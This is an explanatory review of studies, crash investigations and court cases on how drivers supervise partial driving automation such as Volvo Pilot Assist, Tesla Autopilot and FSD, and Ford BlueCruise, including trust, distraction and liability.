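Drivers can also relax when an update removes small failures. After a 2017 update to Volvo's partial automation, a researcher noticed that the automated steering stayed on in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane markings. The dropouts had been a nuisance, but they had also shown drivers that the system had limits.

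### Four weeks in a Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring and requires hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

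When the volunteers first received the cars, they were disengaged about equally often whether they drove manually, with cruise control or with Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged when using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. With cruise control alone, they were disengaged no more often than in manual driving, which suggests that drivers relaxed mainly because the car was steering.

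The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes Ian Reagan, the lead researcher, as saying that once drivers had got used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Drivers almost never do this in manual driving, so the ratio could be this large even if they seldom drove hands-free with lane centring.

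*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two groups to the original ten drivers, who became group A, for a total of 29 drivers from the Boston area. Group B drove after the 2017 update, and group C after a second update in 2018 that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and noted when drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects. The table shows the percentage of time drivers spent on these activities and the percentage they spent with both hands off the wheel.

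| Group and mode | Activities, weeks 1–2 | Activities, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 | Hours recorded (weeks 1–2, 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 15.9, 13.6 |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 14.6, 9.2 |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.4, 0.6 |
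| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 15.6, 17.1 |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 18.0, 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were cautious at first and did less besides driving when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove manually. In the second two weeks, they did more with Pilot Assist on. Reagan and colleagues think that drivers paid less attention once they had used the system enough to trust it.

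The recordings behind this pattern are short. The ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only one hour in the second fortnight, so their 6.2% of time with both hands off the wheel amounts to less than four minutes. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving. One or two people on a few trips could have produced much of either increase.

Group B also changed differently from group A. Its drivers almost never let go of the wheel, and they used electronics less in the second fortnight. The increase came from activities such as eating and grooming, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of their time with Pilot Assist. A driver can eat while looking at the road, so these figures do not measure how long anyone looked away.

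Drivers may also have got used to the borrowed car and the cameras. In group A, activities besides driving rose by 13 percentage points with Pilot Assist, but they also rose by about 5 points in manual driving. The manual figure is a rough measure of how much drivers would have changed anyway, so attributing the whole 13-point rise to Pilot Assist would overstate its effect.

Another possible cause is that cautious drivers stopped using Pilot Assist. All three groups used it less in the second fortnight. If one driver is distracted 2% of the time and another 20%, and both use the system equally at first, the average is 11%. If the first driver then stops using it, the average rises to 20%, although neither driver has become more distracted. Reagan and colleagues accept that losing drivers who tried the system carefully and then abandoned it probably exaggerated the difference.

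Group C's data are the best evidence linking automation with distraction, because they cover nearly 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. The drivers spent about a third of that time on other activities, roughly twice the share in manual driving. They did so from the first fortnight, so they did not relax gradually over the month. They may have relaxed within a few trips, before the researchers' first comparison period ended.

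For this group, the researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways. Their training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. This group also used newer software. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the team could not be sure the software changes had caused the differences.

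According to the same statement, all three groups did more non-driving activities when they used Pilot Assist. For groups A and B, this is true only in the second fortnight. Their figures for the whole month, weighted by the hours recorded, are slightly lower with Pilot Assist than in manual driving (about 11% against 14% for group A, and 11% against 12% for group B).

The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues), appeared in 2025, but the team made the last recordings in May 2019, in cars from 2017. Reagan and colleagues also say it is unclear whether drivers are safer with or without partial automation. Drivers who eat while the car steers may be safer than those who eat while steering themselves, unless the automation leads them to eat at the wheel much more often.

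### A month in a Tesla

For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation, 12 of them men. Each received a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on. The car checked for force on the steering wheel and did not yet use its cabin camera to monitor attention.

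The researchers analysed the periods around the car's attention reminders, from ten seconds before each one to ten seconds after. For reminders that did not escalate to a louder warning, they found these changes between the first week and the fourth:

| Behaviour around a reminder | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| No hands on the wheel | Up 33 percentage points |
| One hand on the wheel | Down 26 points |
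| Two hands on the wheel | Down 7 points |
| Looking down or over the shoulder | Up 9 points |
| Looking at the central display | Down 8 points |
| Activities unrelated to driving | Up 9 points |

Drivers took their hands off the wheel much more, but the time they spent looking at the road must have changed little, because glances down or over the shoulder increased by about as much as glances at the display fell. In a Model 3, the display shows the speed and what Autopilot is doing. New users may look at it often to learn how the system works, and less once they understand it. Some of the change in drivers' behavior is therefore probably due to learning, but the rise in activities unrelated to driving looks more like relaxing.

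Drivers also learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before the warnings escalated. They may have let go more often partly because they knew when they would have to touch it again, and not only because they trusted the system more.

These figures describe selected moments, because the car issued a reminder only when it detected too little force on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues did not measure drivers' behavior over whole trips or compare it with manual driving. In about a third of the periods, they also could not see where drivers were looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

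The researchers also could not separate the effects of familiarity with Autopilot from those of familiarity with the car, because both were new to every participant. Tesla installed 12 software versions in the cars during the project, and the researchers did not examine their effects. It is unclear whether behaviour had settled by the fourth week. The same group is now recording Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods.

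Other recordings suggest that driving hands-free with Autopilot is not unusual. Reagan and colleagues cite Morando and colleagues (2021), who tracked Tesla drivers' glances and steering from switching Autopilot on to switching it off, and saw a much higher proportion of hands-free driving than in the Volvos. Reagan and colleagues also cite that study, along with several other field studies, as evidence that drivers using partial automation spend more time looking down or inside the car.

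Glances just before a driver switches the automation off need careful interpretation. Drivers who choose to take over have often already seen a reason to, so they are likely to be watching more closely than they were a minute earlier, and more closely than drivers who miss a silent failure and never take over.

### No difference on the first drives

*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that automation does not immediately dull drivers. The Utah study tested 71 people aged 21 to 64 who had never used partial automation. They drove a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo on two interstate highways, covering the same roads manually and with the automation on. Each session lasted about 20 minutes.

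The researchers measured drivers' heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, and reaction time. Heart rate indicated arousal, or how physically alert the driver was. The variation between heartbeats indicated mental effort, because it tends to shrink when a person works harder. For the reaction test, drivers wore a small motor on the arm that buzzed every three to five seconds, and pressed a switch as quickly as they could each time. People respond more slowly when they are mentally busy or drowsy.

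None of the three measurements differed significantly between manual and automated driving, in either age group or any of the cars. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Lohani and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models account for the data. The factors of 0.0002 to 0.0004 mean that the data were 2,500 to 5,000 times more likely under a model without automation than under one with it. These ratios probably overstate the evidence against an effect of automation, because the model with automation also allowed that effect to vary by age and car, and the comparison penalises the extra complexity.

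The reaction times support the same conclusion without that complication. Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on in seven of the eight combinations of age group and car, but the average difference was only about 14 milliseconds. A car at 110 km/h travels less than half a metre in that time.

The result applies to new users on short drives. They were trying to follow the researchers' instructions to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and a research assistant sat beside them. The buzzing motor also gave them something to do every few seconds, which may have kept them more alert than an owner driving alone. The researchers warn that experienced users may respond differently.

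A driver can also have a normal level of arousal without watching the road. Someone typing an urgent message may have a normal heart rate and be mentally busy, yet fail to notice that the car ahead has stopped.

The Utah findings fit the first two weeks of Volvo groups A and B, when drivers did not engage in more non-driving activities with the automation on than with it off. They fit less well with group C, whose drivers were already busy with other things in that period. These drivers chose when to use the system on their own trips, with no researcher in the car.

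A later experiment by an overlapping team suggests that supervising the automation does not always become easier with practice. As Reagan and colleagues describe it, McDonnell and colleagues (2023) tested new users, let them drive the cars as their own for six weeks, and then tested them again on the same routes. Workload was similar with and without automation in the first test, but higher with automation in the second. Between the tests, workload with automation fell only on the simpler of the two interstates.

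This finding may be compatible with the field trials, in which drivers spent more time using phones and eating. McDonnell and colleagues measured effort on set routes, while the field trials recorded what people did on their own journeys. A driver who has learned what the car gets wrong may work harder while watching it, but watch it for less of the time.

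## What drivers do when the automation fails: controlled experiments

Field recordings show how drivers behave while the automation works, but serious errors are so rare that a month of driving may contain none. In experiments, researchers stage the error so that every participant meets the same obstacle at the same distance. They can then compare what drivers do with how safe or in control they say they felt. They can also change one thing at a time, such as whether drivers must hold the wheel.

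### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed automation or worked as test drivers, on a track near Gothenburg. Each sat at the wheel of a self-steering Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again. When that car moved aside, they had about three seconds left.

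In the first experiment, the researchers gave 30 drivers short instructions to supervise a "self-driving car" and did not remind them to pay attention. The car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six drivers steered away, but only one did so before the braking began. During the half hour, 11 of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

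The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the car neither braked nor warned them. All received reminders if they looked away for too long. Sixteen had read a short manual on the car's limits. The other 60 had attended a training session about a week earlier, where they learned that the car would not react to some obstacles. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same 76 drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and counted any contact with the obstacle as a crash.

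| Preparation | Hands on the wheel required | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training session | No | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training session | No | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Training session | Yes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training session | Yes | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |
| All | | | 76 | 21 (28%) |

The reminders improved how drivers watched the road, and nobody in the group that read the manual looked away for more than eight seconds. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, but more than a quarter of the drivers still hit something they were looking at.

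Among the drivers who attended the training session, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. These groups are too small to show that the rule has no effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a crash rate about 16 percentage points lower with the rule to one about 29 points higher. But the drivers who held the wheel did not steer any earlier. They began a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and the difference was not significant.

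Holding the wheel may help more when the car makes a steering error, because the driver can feel the wheel move and resist it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers corrected the drift more successfully if the car made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to watch the road.

### Expecting the car to act

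Drivers may fail to avoid an obstacle because they are looking away and don't know it is there, or because they see it but expect the car to avoid it. A cabin camera can detect when a driver is looking away, but a driver who is watching the road and waiting for the car to act looks the same as one who is ready to take over.

One driver in the manual group was about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go around the bag. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. About half of them never turned the wheel, and none braked.

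After the drive, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 46 drivers with high trust and 26 with low trust, leaving out four whose ratings were in the middle. The table shows when the typical driver in each group responded, measured as the time left before reaching the obstacle.

| Response | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
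| Showed surprise, for example by leaning forward | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Put hands on the wheel, if they were off it | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Began to steer | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

The high-trust drivers noticed that something was wrong at about the same time as the other group, but they began to steer 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that time. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

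Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how quickly an obstacle appears to grow as the car approaches it. A person driving by hand brakes or steers when the obstacle grows faster than it should. A driver who expects the automation to brake accepts more of this growth before reacting, because the car usually brakes at about that point. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study with a similar result. When adaptive cruise control failed silently behind a braking vehicle, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

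More than half of the high-trust drivers (25 of 46) still avoided the obstacle. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, so those who hit it may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing.

The drivers who crashed had also watched the road less beforehand, looking ahead about 70% of the time just before the obstacle came into view, compared with about 86% for the others. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants and linked crashing to looking at the road too little, staring at the middle of it, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Drivers who expect the car to cope may therefore also see less reason to look, which would make camera checks more useful than they seem from the last few seconds alone.

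An earlier error did not put every driver on guard. Fifteen minutes into the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers in the manual group did not intervene. The car eventually steered itself back, so those who waited may have learned to expect it to correct its own errors.

Some drivers may have taken the obstacle less seriously than they would have on a public road. A safety driver sat in the back, and two of the five who hit the bag in the manual group said they had decided not to intervene. But in the later experiment, eight of 30 drivers hit the bag and eight of 30 hit the inflatable car, so reluctance to swerve for rubbish cannot explain all the crashes. Nobody drove the same course by hand, so we don't know how many attentive drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation. The 28% is the share of drivers who crashed once the car had failed, so the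 risk per kilometre also depends on how often cars fail in this way.

### When the car avoids the obstacle

Drivers are right not to intervene if the car is about to avoid the obstacle. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) studied this case with 36 people aged 30 to 75 in Virginia. An experimenter in the back seat controlled the car to imitate automation. Participants knew that this person could take over or assist the automation if necessary.

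Participants first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving, partial automation and a Level 3 mode. The test took place on a closed track, with the car in Level 3 mode at about 72 km/h. The vehicle ahead moved to reveal a cardboard box, and the participant's car either braked to a stop or steered around it. Both manoeuvres were firm, at about 0.3 g, but well short of an emergency stop.

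Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened, one in each kind of manoeuvre, both safely. About a third reached towards the wheel. Drivers intervened more often in some simulator studies that Britten and colleagues cite, in about 16% to 26% of critical braking manoeuvres. In one study of cars bringing themselves to a safe state, more than half of drivers intervened.

The researchers had told participants that they did not have to watch the road in this mode, and the car made no error, so the result does not show that Level 2 drivers would fail to respond to one. Still, most drivers also stayed passive in the first Volvo experiment, when the car braked by itself. Waiting turned out well in both studies, and each such experience gives drivers more reason to wait again.

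### Steering with the automation or taking turns

The Delft simulator study by George and colleagues tested whether the way drivers and the automation share the wheel changes how drivers respond. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel the car begin a turn and push against it. In traded control, only one has full control at a time, and the driver takes over by turning the wheel hard enough.

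The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel with force feedback. After four practice runs, each participant drove nine runs of about 1.4 km, which took just under two minutes apiece. They steered the first by hand. The other eight were automated, four in each mode, in random order. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcycle, whose position the researchers varied between runs. A second motorcycle posed no danger.

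Besides safety and trust, participants rated five statements after each automated run, based on three of the four properties of meaningful human control. The statements covered whether participants had enough control, felt responsible, understood the car, felt that it understood them, and felt that they and the car were working together. At the end, participants described good and bad experiences in their own words.

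The researchers had predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four of them.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | 0.35 |
| Greatest force the driver used on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
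| Conflict in steering force, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the planned path | No clear difference | – |

The large difference in reaction time should be interpreted carefully because George and colleagues measured it differently in each mode. A reaction began when the driver's force opposed the automation's under shared control, but when the driver took authority from the automation under traded control. A driver who is only holding the wheel may resist a turn as soon as it starts, before deciding to do anything. This resistance is useful, but it does not show that the driver recognised the danger sooner. George and colleagues also counted takeovers differently in the two modes.

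Time to collision is better evidence because it was defined the same way in both modes. It estimates how soon the car would hit the motorcycle if neither changed course. Drivers kept a larger margin with shared control, although the difference was much smaller than in reaction time. The paper does not report how many collisions occurred in either mode, so we can't tell whether shared control prevented any.

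### Feeling understood and feeling in control

George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings. Only one appeared as predicted: the more drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them.

The car followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to each driver's habits, so drivers who felt that it understood them were responding to a wheel that offered little resistance. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to create this feeling. The feeling has both benefits and risks for safety, because a car that steers as the driver would on an ordinary bend may still fail to detect a motorcycle.

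Another of the 15 links was significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Drivers who reacted slowly felt more in control than those who reacted quickly. George and colleagues suggest that feeling in control may make drivers complacent, so they react later, or that a late reaction may require a larger correction, which feels more like taking charge than a slight early movement does.

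They doubt that complacency is the reason, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But this comparison of the two modes does not rule out complacency, because the analysis that linked reaction time to ratings held the mode constant. Shared control could speed up everyone's reactions even if, within each mode, drivers who felt more in control relaxed and reacted later.

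Chance is also a possible explanation. If none of the 15 links were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant result. A strict correction for 15 tests requires a p-value below about 0.003. The link between conflict and feeling understood meets this threshold (p = 0.001), but the link between slow reactions and feeling in control does not (p = 0.014).

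The other results came from exploratory tests, which George and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Drivers rated shared control higher on control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The modes did not differ clearly in how understood or how responsible drivers felt.

The researchers also looked for unpredicted links between nine measures of behaviour and seven ratings, first across all runs and then in each mode separately. They report about a dozen significant links from about 170 tests, of which eight or nine would look significant by chance. For instance, drivers seemed to feel safer when the car moved smoothly, and to trust it more on runs where it had strayed further from its planned path. The second link is odd if trust means leaving the driving to the car, but these drivers may have been rating how well things went after their own corrections.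 The researchers describe the relation between time to collision and feeling understood as positive, but the coefficient they report is negative, so the direction of that link is unclear.

### What the Delft drivers said

Some drivers' comments help explain why they preferred shared control. With shared control, they could steer at any moment and had little resistance to overcome. With traded control, they described abrupt takeovers, after which they had to get used to the steering again. In both modes, drivers disliked a wheel that pushed against what they wanted to do. One felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash. Another felt less in control because they could not change the speed.

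Participants rated their responsibility fairly high with both traded and shared control. One saw their role as that of a supervisor with traded control and a driver with shared control. Others felt less responsible on a straight, monotonous road or in light traffic, and more responsible while overtaking. One felt less responsible with shared control because the wheel seemed to force them into certain moves, and another felt less responsible with traded control because they weren't touching the wheel. One participant felt more responsible because they distrusted the system.

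Many of these reasons come from only one or two people. Two researchers checked 57 possible factors against the answers and initially agreed on 38 of them, then resolved the rest through discussion.

George and colleagues present the study mainly as a test of their method. Participants were 23 to 36 years old and were students or researchers at the university, or their contacts. Many had little experience with automated cars. They felt no movement, faced no physical danger and could not brake, though braking is often the obvious response on a real road. The steering modes were deliberately simple and lacked the warnings a commercial system might give, so the results do not show that every form of shared control is better than every form of traded control.

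### Simulators as a starting point for interviews

In *A qualitative examination of drivers' responses to partially automated vehicles*, 68 people with an average age of 43 talked about automated cars after a 20-minute simulated drive in one, which included some periods of manual control. They said they needed to trust the system to work as expected and to drive much as a person would, including how it managed speed. They also talked about cost and hacking, and looked forward to less stress and the chance to do other things on the way.

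Participants hoped to do other things while the car drove, which would suit a fully self-driving car but would make them worse supervisors in a Level 2 car. The interviews also covered whether they would want to own a fully self-driving car. People who have just tried supervising may therefore still judge automation by what they want from a car that needs no supervision.

*Handing over the Keys* (2019) examined the experience of giving up control. In separate sessions, twelve drivers used a normal simulated car and one that monitored their behaviour and took evasive action when it detected danger. The second car supervised the driver, which is almost the reverse of partial automation, where the driver supervises the car. The interviews revealed concerns about losing agency and confidence, and about moving between manual and automated control. The study also identified opportunities to design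 systems that add to drivers' abilities and help them learn, instead of replacing those abilities.

We can't tell from either study whether a participant who trusted the car would have caught its errors. Some of the themes recur among long-term users. Owners also tied trust to predictable driving, and some of Mukherjee's participants had lost confidence in their manual driving after months with Tesla's system. The simulator drivers raised a similar concern after a short session, so the concern may be partly an immediate reaction to giving up control and not always a sign of fading skill.

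### Where actions and accounts disagree

The experiments support what many owners said about trust and readiness. In the Delft interviews, drivers were least prepared to take over with the system they trusted most, and on the Volvo track only high-trust drivers crashed. Comments from simulator participants also match owners' complaints about cars that act too early, too late or against the driver's intentions.

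The clearest disagreement is over drivers' belief that they can always step in. One owner felt safe because he could take over at any time. The Volvo participants also knew they could always override the car, but 21 of 76 did not do so in time. To do that, they first had to realise that the car would not act.

In interviews published by LSE, one group of Autopilot drivers had learned how the car might behave in different situations, prepared their responses, and become more confident that they were in control. This knowledge should help with errors they have seen before. But if the link found in the Delft simulator between feeling in control and reacting slowly is real, a driver's confidence is a poor guide to how quickly he will respond to an unfamiliar error.

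Readiness also depends on how noticeable the problem is. In an older experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly. An owner who has braked promptly for many pedestrians may reasonably call himself attentive and still miss a less noticeable failure.

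### Warned drivers and repeated failures

The drivers in the Delft simulator knew that the car might make dangerous errors, and they encountered one on every automated run. After two or three runs, a participant could learn to watch the motorcycles, even without knowing which one was in danger. Researchers in another simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, constantly reminded participants of other road users and expected the reminders to keep attention high. Drivers in such studies are probably more alert than most owners of partially automated cars.

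Other features of experiments may make drivers less careful. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and a participant on a test track may assume the researchers would not let anything terrible happen. Because these influences work in opposite directions, we cannot assume that experimental results are a best case for drivers on the road.

Experiments also keep people using a system they might otherwise abandon. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff stopped using the automation for about a month after his car suddenly braked from 80 mph to about 40 mph on a clear interstate. A participant in the Delft simulator who had a similar fright began another automated run a few minutes later.

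The Volvo experiments more closely resemble a rare failure on the road, but half an hour is a short time to build trust. To find out how experienced owners respond, researchers could let people use a system for months and then stage one unannounced failure on a closed track. They would have to choose people who had kept using the automation, and could test each person only once, because participants would expect another failure after the first.

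## What crash investigations and court cases show about responsibility

After a real crash, unlike in a staged failure, investigators have to work out what the car did from its data, the wreckage and what witnesses remember. In the US, several bodies examine crashes for different purposes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines a probable cause and recommends changes. It does not decide legal fault, and US law bars its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Juries in those lawsuits divide fault and award money, prosecutors decide whether to charge the driver with a crime, and the safety regulator NHTSA looks for defects that might require a recall.

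### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was commuting in his Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The car steered into the wedge of road between the highway lanes and an exit lane that split off to the left, and hit the barrier at the end of it, killing him.

According to the NTSB's preliminary report of June 2018, the car began moving left about seven seconds before impact, while following another vehicle. Four seconds before impact it was no longer following anything, and it then accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph (114 km/h) because the cruise control was set to a higher speed. Huang did not brake or steer away. The steering wheel sensor had detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not in the last six.

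A strategy game was active on the driver's phone during the commute, according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He also knew about the fault, because he had corrected Autopilot days earlier when it steered left towards the same spot, and he had told relatives that this had happened there several times.

Tesla said that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. This is probably true, since seven seconds is much longer than the drivers on the Volvo test track had. But the crash also would not have happened if the car had stayed in its lane. *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (NTSB, 2020) includes both causes. The NTSB's case summary lists the system's limitations, Huang's distraction and overreliance, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his engagement.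 The barrier's crash cushion was still damaged from an earlier collision, which made Huang's injuries worse, and the board also criticised the California agencies that had not repaired it.

Huang understood this error better than most owners understand their car's errors, but he still died in the crash. Each earlier correction may even have reassured him that he would catch the next error. His family sued Tesla, which settled on undisclosed terms in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury decided how much each party was at fault.

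### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Wheel sensors played no part in either crash because BlueCruise is a hands-free system.

In San Antonio, Texas, the stationary vehicle was a Honda CR-V in the middle lane of an interstate, at about 9:50 at night. Its driver died, and investigators suspected the driver had been impaired, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. A witness told the NTSB that she had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, then saw in her mirror that another vehicle had hit it. At least one driver therefore saw the Honda in time to avoid it.

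Two people died in a crash in Philadelphia involving a driver using Ford's BlueCruise system. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It linked the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. The driver was travelling about 27 mph (43 km/h) over the limit in a work zone, and the board criticised Ford for letting the system operate at that speed. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. The case had no trial date in March 2026, Newsday reported.

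Ford pointed out that the board had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, but that does not mean the system could handle the situation. When NHTSA upgraded its own BlueCruise investigation in January 2025, it noted that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections. The driver therefore had to respond to them. A driver who had watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months could easily assume it would also stop for a parked vehicle.

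However, the Philadelphia case is weak evidence about how drivers normally supervise these systems, because an intoxicated, speeding driver is dangerous in any car. Nobody can tell from the crash whether BlueCruise made the trip more dangerous by making it feel manageable or kept the car in its lane for longer than the driver could have.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and injured him.

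McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. Tesla argued that no car of that time would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the system too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle. He may not have realised that pressing the accelerator prevented it from braking.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists what Tesla owes:

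| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The two compensation payments are Tesla's one-third share of a total of about $129 million. The jury imposed punitive damages, which punish conduct instead of compensating for a loss, only on Tesla. That is why Tesla faces such a large judgment despite having the smaller share of fault. McGee had already settled separately with the plaintiffs.

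Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). It asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside. One of its objections was that jurors had heard public claims about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence had "more than supported" the verdict.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that jurors had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash. Business and insurance groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate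 $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) described Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly liable even when the driver was plainly inattentive. Another jury could weigh similar facts differently, so the one-third share does not set a standard for other cases.

### NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility

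In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how FSD performs when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs the cameras. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation covers all vehicles equipped with FSD, an estimated 3,203,754, whether or not they have failed.

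NHTSA is investigating software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. It has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and is examining six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact, so drivers had little or no warning.

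Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

In a letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla for its research on drivers' reaction times, and which hand positions and activities the company considers acceptable. It also asks why Tesla changed the alert for impaired visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. A less insistent alert reduces unnecessary interruptions, but drivers may be slower to notice it when they need to intervene.

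In the letter, NHTSA lists 15 examples of publicity and asks whether each is accurate. In one, a user asked about texting while FSD was driving, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Tesla claimed that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Such statements could undermine the instruction to supervise, but every post on the list came after the fatal crash of November 2023, so none of them could have misled that driver. NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged in this letter.

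NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations with FSD on, mostly at junctions. It says the investigation may extend to railway crossings, like the one a Delft participant described.

### When the driver's account is the main evidence

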